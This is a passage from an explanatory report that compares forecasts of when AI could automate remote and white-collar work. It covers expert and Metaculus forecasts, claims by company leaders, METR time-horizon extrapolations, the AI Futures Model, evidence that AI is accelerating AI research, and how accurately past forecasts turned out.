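Cotra agreed that this was the most likely route but expected more difficulties. The models of 2023 were poor at learning unfamiliar skills from a few examples and behaved erratically on unusual inputs. She thought developers could work around both problems with larger models and a lot of engineering, but that this would take time. Useful products had also arrived about two years later than she had expected. In 2023 companies could still train much larger models just by spending more on existing chips. Cotra expected this easy growth to end in three or four years, and gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace 99% of remote jobs before then. After that, progress would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories.

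Kokotajlo and Cotra also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo replied that the law applies to plans people imagine step by step, but not to trends such as the growth of computing power. He could imagine the necessary steps happening by 2025, so he had doubled the time to allow for delays and arrived at 2027.

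Erdil's date was much later mainly because he doubted the model. He gave a 50% chance that, thirty years later, he would judge that models of this kind had captured most of what mattered. In that scenario he would roughly agree with Cotra, whose median was 2036, so it adds only about 25 percentage points to his probability of AGI by that year. If the models were wrong, he saw no other clear path to AGI, so that scenario would add little for decades. This is a sensible way to handle a model that might be wrong, but it makes the median very sensitive to the 50%. At 80%, the first scenario alone would add 40 points by 2036.

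AI has since progressed faster than in Erdil's central scenario. He thought AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad within five years, and Gizmodo reports that a Google system did so in July 2025, less than two years later. He expected systems in the early 2030s to lose coherence over long chains of thought and struggle to debug complex code. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026 and found that it could run 20 to 50 agents in parallel, start and stop its own experiments, and stay coherent across billions of tokens (the fragments of text a model processes).

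Erdil had also agreed that he would move substantially towards Kokotajlo's view if an AI could get decent at an unfamiliar genre of video game after about an hour of play. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI has to work out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. These games are much simpler than commercial ones, so this is not quite the demonstration Kokotajlo described, but it is evidence on the point Erdil considered important.

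None of this shows that AI can replace 99% of remote workers, since much of the evidence concerns software and mathematics. Erdil made a related argument in a later Epoch AI essay, *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*. He wrote that people who expect full automation soon are extrapolating a trend, but no benchmark measures how much remote work AI can automate. He added that extrapolating labour's share of the economy instead would give a date a century or more away. He is right that there is no obvious scale of "intelligence" on which remote work has a known place. But labour's share is a poor measure of feasibility, which is what the 2023 question was about, because it would hardly change until employers had adopted the technology.

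The participants have since changed their dates by different amounts:

- **Kokotajlo** still had a median of 2027 for AGI when he looked back at 2024 in the comments on *AI Timelines*. He moved to later dates during 2025 and back to earlier ones in 2026, as the AI Futures Project recorded in April. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which he co-wrote, forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027.
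- **Cotra** appears to be the commenter who wrote that her timelines had become "substantially shorter", because AI had improved at tasks lasting a few hours almost twice as fast as she expected. She called her view similar to that of another commenter, who was about halfway between her 2023 forecast and Kokotajlo's. On the geometric mean that he used, halfway between 4 and 13 years is about 7, or roughly 2031. More recently, in a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she has discussed AI that could maintain and expand itself if every human died. The introduction to Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, describes her as thinking this is "nearly imminent". Such an AI would need to do physical work as well, so she presumably expects the automation of remote work no later.
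- **Erdil** seems to have moved least. A question in the comments, apparently to him, implies a median of 2055 at the start of 2025. He had been surprised by AI's progress in mathematics and by the growth in revenue, but thought that progress in coherence over long tasks was still on the trend he had expected.

All three have stayed near Kokotajlo's original date or moved closer to it. If he was right, AI will be able to do nearly all remote jobs by about November 2027.

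### Metaculus and other public forecasts

The median date on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, falls between those of the optimists and the expert panel. Its main AGI question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (Barnett, 2020), has attracted about 1,800 forecasters. Their median was October 2033 in October 2025, but it had moved to September 2032 by March 2026 and to August 2032 by April. The forecasters are far from certain. In late October 2025, a related question by Anthony (2020) had a median of June 2033 and a range from October 2028 to June 2045.

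According to a copy of the criteria for *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, a single system must reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges ask difficult questions and can send images and audio. It must also do well on written tests of knowledge and programming, and be able to control a robot that assembles a complicated model car from instructions. The question doesn't measure work, though people often quote its forecast as a date for AI that can do human work.

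The robot requirement makes the date later than it would be for non-physical work alone. The other criteria are easier to meet than the demands of a job, since an AI could hold a convincing conversation for two hours without being able to manage a client's accounts for a year. The Metaculus median could therefore be too late or too early for non-physical jobs, depending on whether robots or long projects prove harder.

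FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than people, which is a closer match to this section's question. It charts changes in the forecasts of 15 people and groups, including Metaculus, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil, though it notes that some of their definitions fit this description only loosely. Most of the forecasts moved earlier between 2023 and 2025, and several moved later during 2025. Everyone who changed a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

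This agreement about direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters read each other's work and react to the same new models. FutureSearch points out that a good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next change. Forecasters who expect to move their dates earlier again next quarter should move them now.

The trend has continued since April. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists people who changed their minds after METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also reports that many sceptics remain.

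### What company leaders have said about office work

Company leaders have given some of the earliest dates, and some of them concern jobs rather than capabilities.

| Speaker | Date | Claim | When to judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI will "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's presidential term | January 2029 |
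| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years | May 2030 |
| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft | February 2026 | AI will automate most white-collar tasks in 12 to 18 months | August 2027 |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI | September 2026 | AGI is here | Now, given a definition |

Amodei made the prediction about entry-level jobs to the news site Axios, adding that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%. The prediction goes further than a forecast of AGI in that employers would also have to use the AI and stop hiring people. But it covers only half of entry-level office jobs and no senior ones. Because Amodei said only that this "could" happen, the claim will be hard to refute even in 2030.

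Amodei's claim about capabilities is easier to test. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines what Anthropic means by "powerful AI", which he describes as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The system could also work through every channel available to a person working virtually, including text, audio and video. That is close to an excellent remote worker, so if the system exists on schedule, it will largely settle whether most non-physical jobs can be automated.

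Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most tasks people do sitting at a computer would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months". His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff. The sentence could mean that AI will be able to do these tasks or that it will actually be doing them. A product that can draft most contracts might exist by August 2027, but law firms would have to reorganise very quickly to hand over most of their work by then. In 2025, Gizmodo described Suleyman as a non-believer who had called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", but that view is compatible with his forecast because automating an accountant's tasks doesn't require superintelligence.

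The boldest claim comes from OpenAI. Latent Space reports that when the company launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said AGI is already here. At the same launch, Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, described the model as the automated AI research intern he had wanted. A cheap, tireless intern could be very valuable without meeting the panel's definition of AGI, which requires AI to beat nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

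The newsletter's own tests support a narrower claim, that the model could do much of a junior AI engineer's job, such as monitoring experiments, finding faults and rerunning the experiments. This cost about $100 over two days, compared with $200 to $1,000 a day for a person. That is well within the panel's cost limit, though it excludes the time someone spends checking the work. The tests also cover only one occupation, which AI companies have strong reasons to automate first.

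These speakers have a financial interest in being believed. Anthropic and OpenAI sell AI to employers and need investors to fund larger models, Microsoft sells AI assistants for the office work that Suleyman described, and Brockman was launching a product. This incentive doesn't always favour bold predictions, because a warning of 20% unemployment may impress investors but also gives governments a reason to regulate the company. Leaders also see unreleased models before outside forecasters do.

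Company leaders' recent forecasts have been more accurate than their incentives would suggest. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic, while experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress. His rule of thumb is that what leaders predict within six months takes six to 18 months. If the same ratio holds for Suleyman's 18-month forecast, AI will be able to do most white-collar tasks between August 2027 and August 2030. The rule is based on forecasts of AI progress, so it is of little use for predicting when employers will hand those tasks over.

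## How are dates calculated from trends in AI progress?

Few of the panellists or company leaders showed how they arrived at their dates, but the steps in a trend model are explicit. The forecaster picks a measurement that has been growing steadily, decides what level would be high enough for a whole job, and calculates when the measurement will reach that level. Calculations from 2026 data give dates from early 2027 to the mid-2030s, depending on those choices.

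### Extending METR's time horizon

The best-known of these measurements is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, which is usually several times longer than the AI takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals to attempt most of its hundred-odd tasks, which are mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter because the AI has to succeed more often.

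A horizon averages very uneven results. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In spring 2026, the best 80% horizon in METR's measurements was 3.1 hours. Suppose that an AI could replace an office worker once it could complete, at the same success rate, tasks that take a person a full work-year of about 2,000 hours. The number of doublings still needed is

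log₂(2,000 / 3.1) ≈ 9.3

If the horizon doubles every 4 months, this takes 37 months and ends in mid-2029. If it doubles every 7 months, it takes 65 months and ends in late 2031.

The slower rate comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster recently, and Epoch AI tested whether this acceleration was real by fitting several curves to past data and checking which best predicted results not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures it tested, including METR's horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Four months is therefore the better guide to the next year or two, though the speed-up could end because it seems to have one main cause.

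Errors in the time horizon affect the calculated date less than errors in its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the estimates of how long tasks take humans could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster rate.

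### A newer starting point

METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer and some are more open-ended.

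*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the current 80% horizon at 26.7 hours, for the best model on 1 September 2026. Naam derived this figure from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. METR did not measure it, and it implies that the horizon doubled about three times in four or five months, so the conversion may well exaggerate the horizon.

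Naam gives the figure to argue against it. He compares it with data on how AI performs on researchers' actual work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that it is 133 times OpenAI's 80% horizon, which must therefore be about 12 minutes. This comparison is a little unfair, since OpenAI's researchers were not necessarily using the best model in September. When he matches the models, the benchmark horizon is still 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

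| Starting point (80% success) | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours, spring 2026 | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |
| 26.7 hours, September 2026 (Naam's reconstruction) | 6.2 | Autumn 2028 | Spring 2030 |
| 12 minutes, October 2026 (OpenAI's own work, from Naam's ratio) | 13.3 | Early 2031 | Mid-2034 |

Starting from real work instead of benchmarks makes the dates between two and a half and a little over four years later, a smaller delay than the enormous ratios suggest. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If this slower growth continues, both dates in the last row are too early. Four months of data from one company isn't enough to establish the growth rate, however. An 80% horizon is also a harsh measure for real work, because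 if more than a fifth of the tasks are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing file, no AI could reach 80% at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received.

### Why the finishing line is a guess

Nobody has shown that a work-year is the right threshold. Requiring three work-years would add only about six months at the faster rate, because tripling the target adds 1.6 doublings. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, made a change of this size in early 2026, when he lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

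AI might reach any time horizon on these tasks and still be unable to automate all jobs. METR gives three reasons why even an 8-hour horizon would not be enough. First, the people it times are like new hires who know nothing about the project, so a task that takes them eight hours might take much less time for an experienced employee, who knows things the task description leaves out. Second, the tasks are mostly about software. Third, they have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

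Equal multiples of the horizon may not be equally hard to achieve either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed that range by 2025, so part of the growth behind the long-run trend may have been unusually easy to achieve.

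### The AI Futures Model

A straight extrapolation also leaves out the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released at the end of 2025, accounts for this possibility. Its basic quantity is effective compute, which is the computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A company that finds a method twice as efficient doubles its effective compute without buying more chips.

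**Automating coding.** The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), and the forecaster has to estimate how much effective compute the AC requires. The original version relied on METR's time horizon. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two alternatives in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, revenue and coding uplift, and they prefer coding uplift. Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, so an uplift of 1 means no speedup.

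Their simplest calculation assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the AC stage. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the AC stage in May 2028. This date depends heavily on the estimate of present uplift. An earlier METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to join an experiment that might stop them from using it. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030.

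**Automating research taste.** With an AC, a company has practically unlimited programmers, but people still decide what to try. The second stage automates research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right lessons from them. In the model, AI's research taste improves with effective compute until it passes that of the best human researchers, at which point the company has a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

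**From SAR to TED-AI.** In the last stage, AI researchers improve the algorithms used to build their successors. Each improvement adds research ability, but the remaining improvements are harder to find. If the first effect is stronger, progress keeps accelerating, and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) follows soon after SAR. In August the modellers began accounting for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better software, which made very fast jumps less likely.

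AI speeds up its own development at every stage. An AI that handles a tenth of the coding today brings the next improvement forward slightly, and that improvement brings the following one forward a little more.

### How the authors' dates moved

In April 2025, the forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Their own median forecasts were later than that. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one member of the team wrote that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" had just moved from 2027 to 2028, and suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

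| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s (range for the rest of the team) |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The last row is the most striking because SAR is a later and harder milestone than AC. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that AC would not arrive until after October 2070. Within three months, he thought SAR would probably arrive the following year.

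### The November 2026 update

The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training and staffing. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI.

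In their November update, Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, from roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, where 0.9 is the extra progress beyond the old rate. At that pace, AI lets Anthropic make a year's progress in about seven months. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November.

They then calculated the date of SAR in several ways.

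| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report, exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point of the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model of AI improving its own software | During 2027 |
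| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods start from Anthropic's own data or METR's report on it. The last method is the weakest. It runs a model thousands of times and keeps the runs that fit new evidence. This is normally reasonable, but here the evidence fell in the extreme tail of the model's predictions, so the runs that were kept have unusual settings. The forecasters looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. February 2027 is the right answer only if the model's original settings were wrong and its structure was right.

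Weighing all this, the forecasters all expect SAR in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%. They describe TED-AI here as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Both forecasts concern feasibility, not adoption, and assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, though the forecasters are urgently calling for one.

### Did the pace really double?

METR's result depends on which models go into the calculation. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices give speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. If 1.4 is correct and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is only about 1.3.

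The data might also show a jump rather than a lasting change of speed. In May, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large increase in training compute could explain the scores of Mythos, a new and larger Anthropic model. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and argued that a jump with Mythos, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate, fits about as well. That is still an acceleration, though a smaller one. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could see only the jump, but he says the unreleased models rule that out.

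Outsiders can't check most of this because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Mowshowitz takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one, and METR took no payment from Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Anthropic's own estimates were similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company publicly put its speed-up below a factor of two in August, while the central estimate in its private report was just under two. METR used figures in that report to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. But these estimates come from the same company's data, so they are not independent confirmation.

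The 80% is less certain than the 1.9. METR calls it substantially uncertain and cannot publish its reasons. Much of the other evidence on how far AI helps researchers comes from asking them. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report was weak evidence because of its small sample, its wording and people's difficulty in judging their own productivity. In a later survey, from April, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold speed-up on average, but Ryan Greenblatt doubted that result in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

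Less subjective measurements do show large effects. METR (2026) estimated in July, from the growth in code written at Anthropic, that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. If programmers produce eight times as much code and coding used to take half their time, a standard formula implies that their total output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful when AI writes it.

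METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that assumption with an experiment. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up from the newer model alone. The experiment was a pilot with a single task, which had an unusually clear measure of success.

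### How much can faster researchers speed up research?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, now at METR, argues that a doubling of progress implies a far larger effect on researchers.

Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Growth in training compute has not sped up, so software must supply all of the extra progress. If software used to supply half of all progress, it must now improve three times as fast for total progress to double, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. Cotra uses a factor of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

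Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important and can partly replace each other:

speed of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computers, tripling the speed of progress requires nine times the labour, so a speedup of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10, close to the factor of 12 that Anthropic staff informally report.

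The step most open to dispute is the square root. It allows research to go as fast as anyone likes, given enough labour. But a thousand brilliant researchers who share one computer would mostly be waiting for it. A harmonic mean captures this better:

speed = 2 / (1/labour + 1/experiment compute)

With compute fixed at 1, ten times the labour now gives a speed of 1.8, and infinite labour gives only 2. If this formula were right, AI researchers could never more than double the pace of software progress without more chips.

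METR's figures can help to choose between the formulas. If overall progress is now twice as fast, software is improving about three times as fast, which the second formula rules out. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, software is improving 1.8 times as fast. The second formula would then fit well, and most of the possible speed-up would already have happened. Whether the true figure is 1.4 or 1.9 is therefore evidence about whether AI research can accelerate much further. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

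### From AI research to other desk work

Even a correct date for SAR would not show when accounting could be automated. METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, but it expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in one kind of work is a hundred times shorter than in software, that work is 6.6 doublings behind. The lag would be a little over two years if the horizon doubles every four months, and nearly four years if it doubles every seven.

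Those delays rest on the assumption that every field improves at the same rate, which may not hold because companies train AI most easily on work that a computer can mark, such as code and mathematics. Newsroom America reports that two of METR's November tasks depended on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and scored philosophical arguments worse than people did. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so weak judgment could delay SAR as well.

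In the AI Futures Model, SAR largely solves this problem, because superhuman researchers would work out how to teach AI the remaining jobs. This is plausible for skills that AI can learn from existing documents, but less convincing for skills where feedback is slow. If it takes a year to find out whether a client was happy with some advice, adding researchers won't shorten the wait.

### Economic models and the case for later dates

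Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) addressed this spread across jobs. Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate 100%. His best guess was that full automation would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, this would take four years, but his median was about three because, in his model, AI that can automate 20% of tasks also attracts investment and speeds up research. The toy model in the November update is much faster, reaching superintelligence in about a year if better software alone can sustain the acceleration.

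Epoch AI's 2025 GATE model covers the whole economy instead of one company's research. In the model, investors decide how much to spend on chips and AI research. Their spending increases effective compute, which raises the share of tasks that AI can do. Automation makes the economy grow, and some of the growth pays for more chips. Tasks that still need people hold back output, so the economy grows fastest when few of them remain. Epoch AI offers GATE as a way to explore assumptions, not as a forecast. The user has to supply the effective compute that full automation requires, which is as uncertain as the horizon threshold.

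Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote GATE, have made the best-known case for later dates. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they evidently think this is possible. That year they also appeared on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in an episode called *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

They argue that AI has gained each major new ability with the help of an enormous increase in compute, and that it still lacks several abilities that remote workers need, such as staying on track through months of work. Compute can't keep growing at the recent rate for long, because the cost of training would become too large a share of the economy. They also doubt that AI researchers could make up for slower compute growth with better software, since new algorithms have mostly come from larger experiments. They expect full automation to come after many industries have adopted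 AI and paid for far more compute, rather than from a burst of progress inside one laboratory.

METR's report is the best evidence so far against the point about software, because Anthropic's progress accelerated without faster growth in training compute. It doesn't refute the point about compute, because compute was still growing. If the 2027 forecasts are right, AI will master desk work before any slowdown in compute growth matters. If AI still can't do desk work when that slowdown begins, Erdil and Besiroglu's later dates become much more likely.

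## How accurate have these forecasts been?

Forecasters have been wrong about AI in both directions. Those who predicted in the 1950s and 1960s that machines would soon match people at everything were decades too early. In recent years, forecasters have more often underestimated how well AI would score on particular tests. Forecasts of job losses should be judged separately, because they depend on what employers do as well as on what machines can do.

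### Early predictions of human-level machines

In a 1957 lecture written by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, Simon told his audience that machines that think, learn and create already existed. He said that in "a visible future" they would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied" (Conversable Economist, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, 2020). In 1965 he predicted that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" (AGIRecord, *Herbert A. Simon*). That is close to HLMI without the condition about cost, and in 1985 no machine came near it.

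Simon's colleagues were more careful. In Michie's 1972 poll, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, the 67 computer scientists divided roughly evenly between expecting human-level machines in 20 years, in 50 years and in more than 50. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* notes that almost three quarters of these predictions had not been proved wrong when that article was written. The 50-year date has since passed, so the people who chose 2022 were also too early, though perhaps not by much. Muehlhauser (2016) examined for Open Philanthropy the popular view that people have repeatedly over-hyped AI. The poll is a useful check on that view because the most famous predictions were more extreme than what most researchers believed.

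*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 dated predictions from the 1950s onwards. Forecasters most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whenever they were writing. The paper also reports that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts', but this finding came from a spreadsheet error. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the public data had no column showing who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column showing whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" rather than, say, a model or an argument. As a result, five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, counted as experts in one row and non-experts in another. Both authors accept the correction.

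Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. The figures were 27% and 23% for other AI researchers, and 13% and 50% for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. The samples are small, and they show that the groups disagreed but not which was more accurate. People may also choose to work on AGI because they already think it is near.

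The clustering of forecasts at 15 to 25 years away is still a reason for caution. The 2023 survey's date for HLMI was 24 years away, within that range. A forecast made in 2026 for 2027 doesn't fit the pattern, and if it is wrong, that will be clear soon.

### Milestones from the surveys of researchers

AI researchers have forecast progress on narrow tasks more accurately. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) checked 32 tasks from the survey. He judged that AI had achieved 10 of them by February 2023, compared with about 9 implied by the respondents' probabilities. Some of these judgments were subjective, and his 90% confidence interval was 7 to 15.

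Levermore also calculated a Brier score to check whether the respondents had picked the right tasks as well as the right total. The score is the average, across tasks, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The respondents scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing all their expected times by 1.5 would have given a score of about 0.26 or 0.27, and shuffling their dates at random among the tasks gave 0.31. They therefore had a fair idea of both the overall pace and the order.

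Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the researchers expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, respondents had expected AI to beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, and robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by mid-2021. Neither had happened by 2023, although AI had started writing high-school essays. If this pattern continues, researchers will tend to predict dates that are too late for desk work and too early for physical work.

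The 2023 survey is more recent, and few of its milestones are due yet. The years below are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance, as reported by Grace and colleagues, except that the approximate year for the bestseller milestone comes from AI Impacts.

| Milestone | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a language model without help | By 2028 | Met early |
| Build a payment-processing website without help | By 2028 | Met early |
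| Write fiction good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2030 | No clear test yet |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not met |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2045 | Partly met: AI proves such theorems, but people often choose them |
| Solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2050 | Met with human guidance |

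The largest miss is in the last row, where the proof came 24 years before the forecast date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

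On a strict reading, the Riemann hypothesis proof doesn't meet the milestone. The full wording that Grace and colleagues gave respondents requires the AI to take a list of unsolved problems and solve one "without more input from humans". Alpöge guided the approach, although he told Mowshowitz that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). But even if AI needed another five years to solve such a problem alone, the forecast would be about 19 years too late.

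The table shows that researchers badly misjudged mathematics, which they had placed among the last things AI would master. It can't show that all the distant dates are too late, because in 2026 the only error anyone can detect in a forecast of 2050 is that it was too late. The wiring date, for example, could still prove too early.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasts for a single year are easier to score because they can be checked when the year ends, however fast AI progresses. Epoch AI reviewed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, but they were mostly junior and expected rapid progress, with half thinking HLMI would exist by 2030.

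| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

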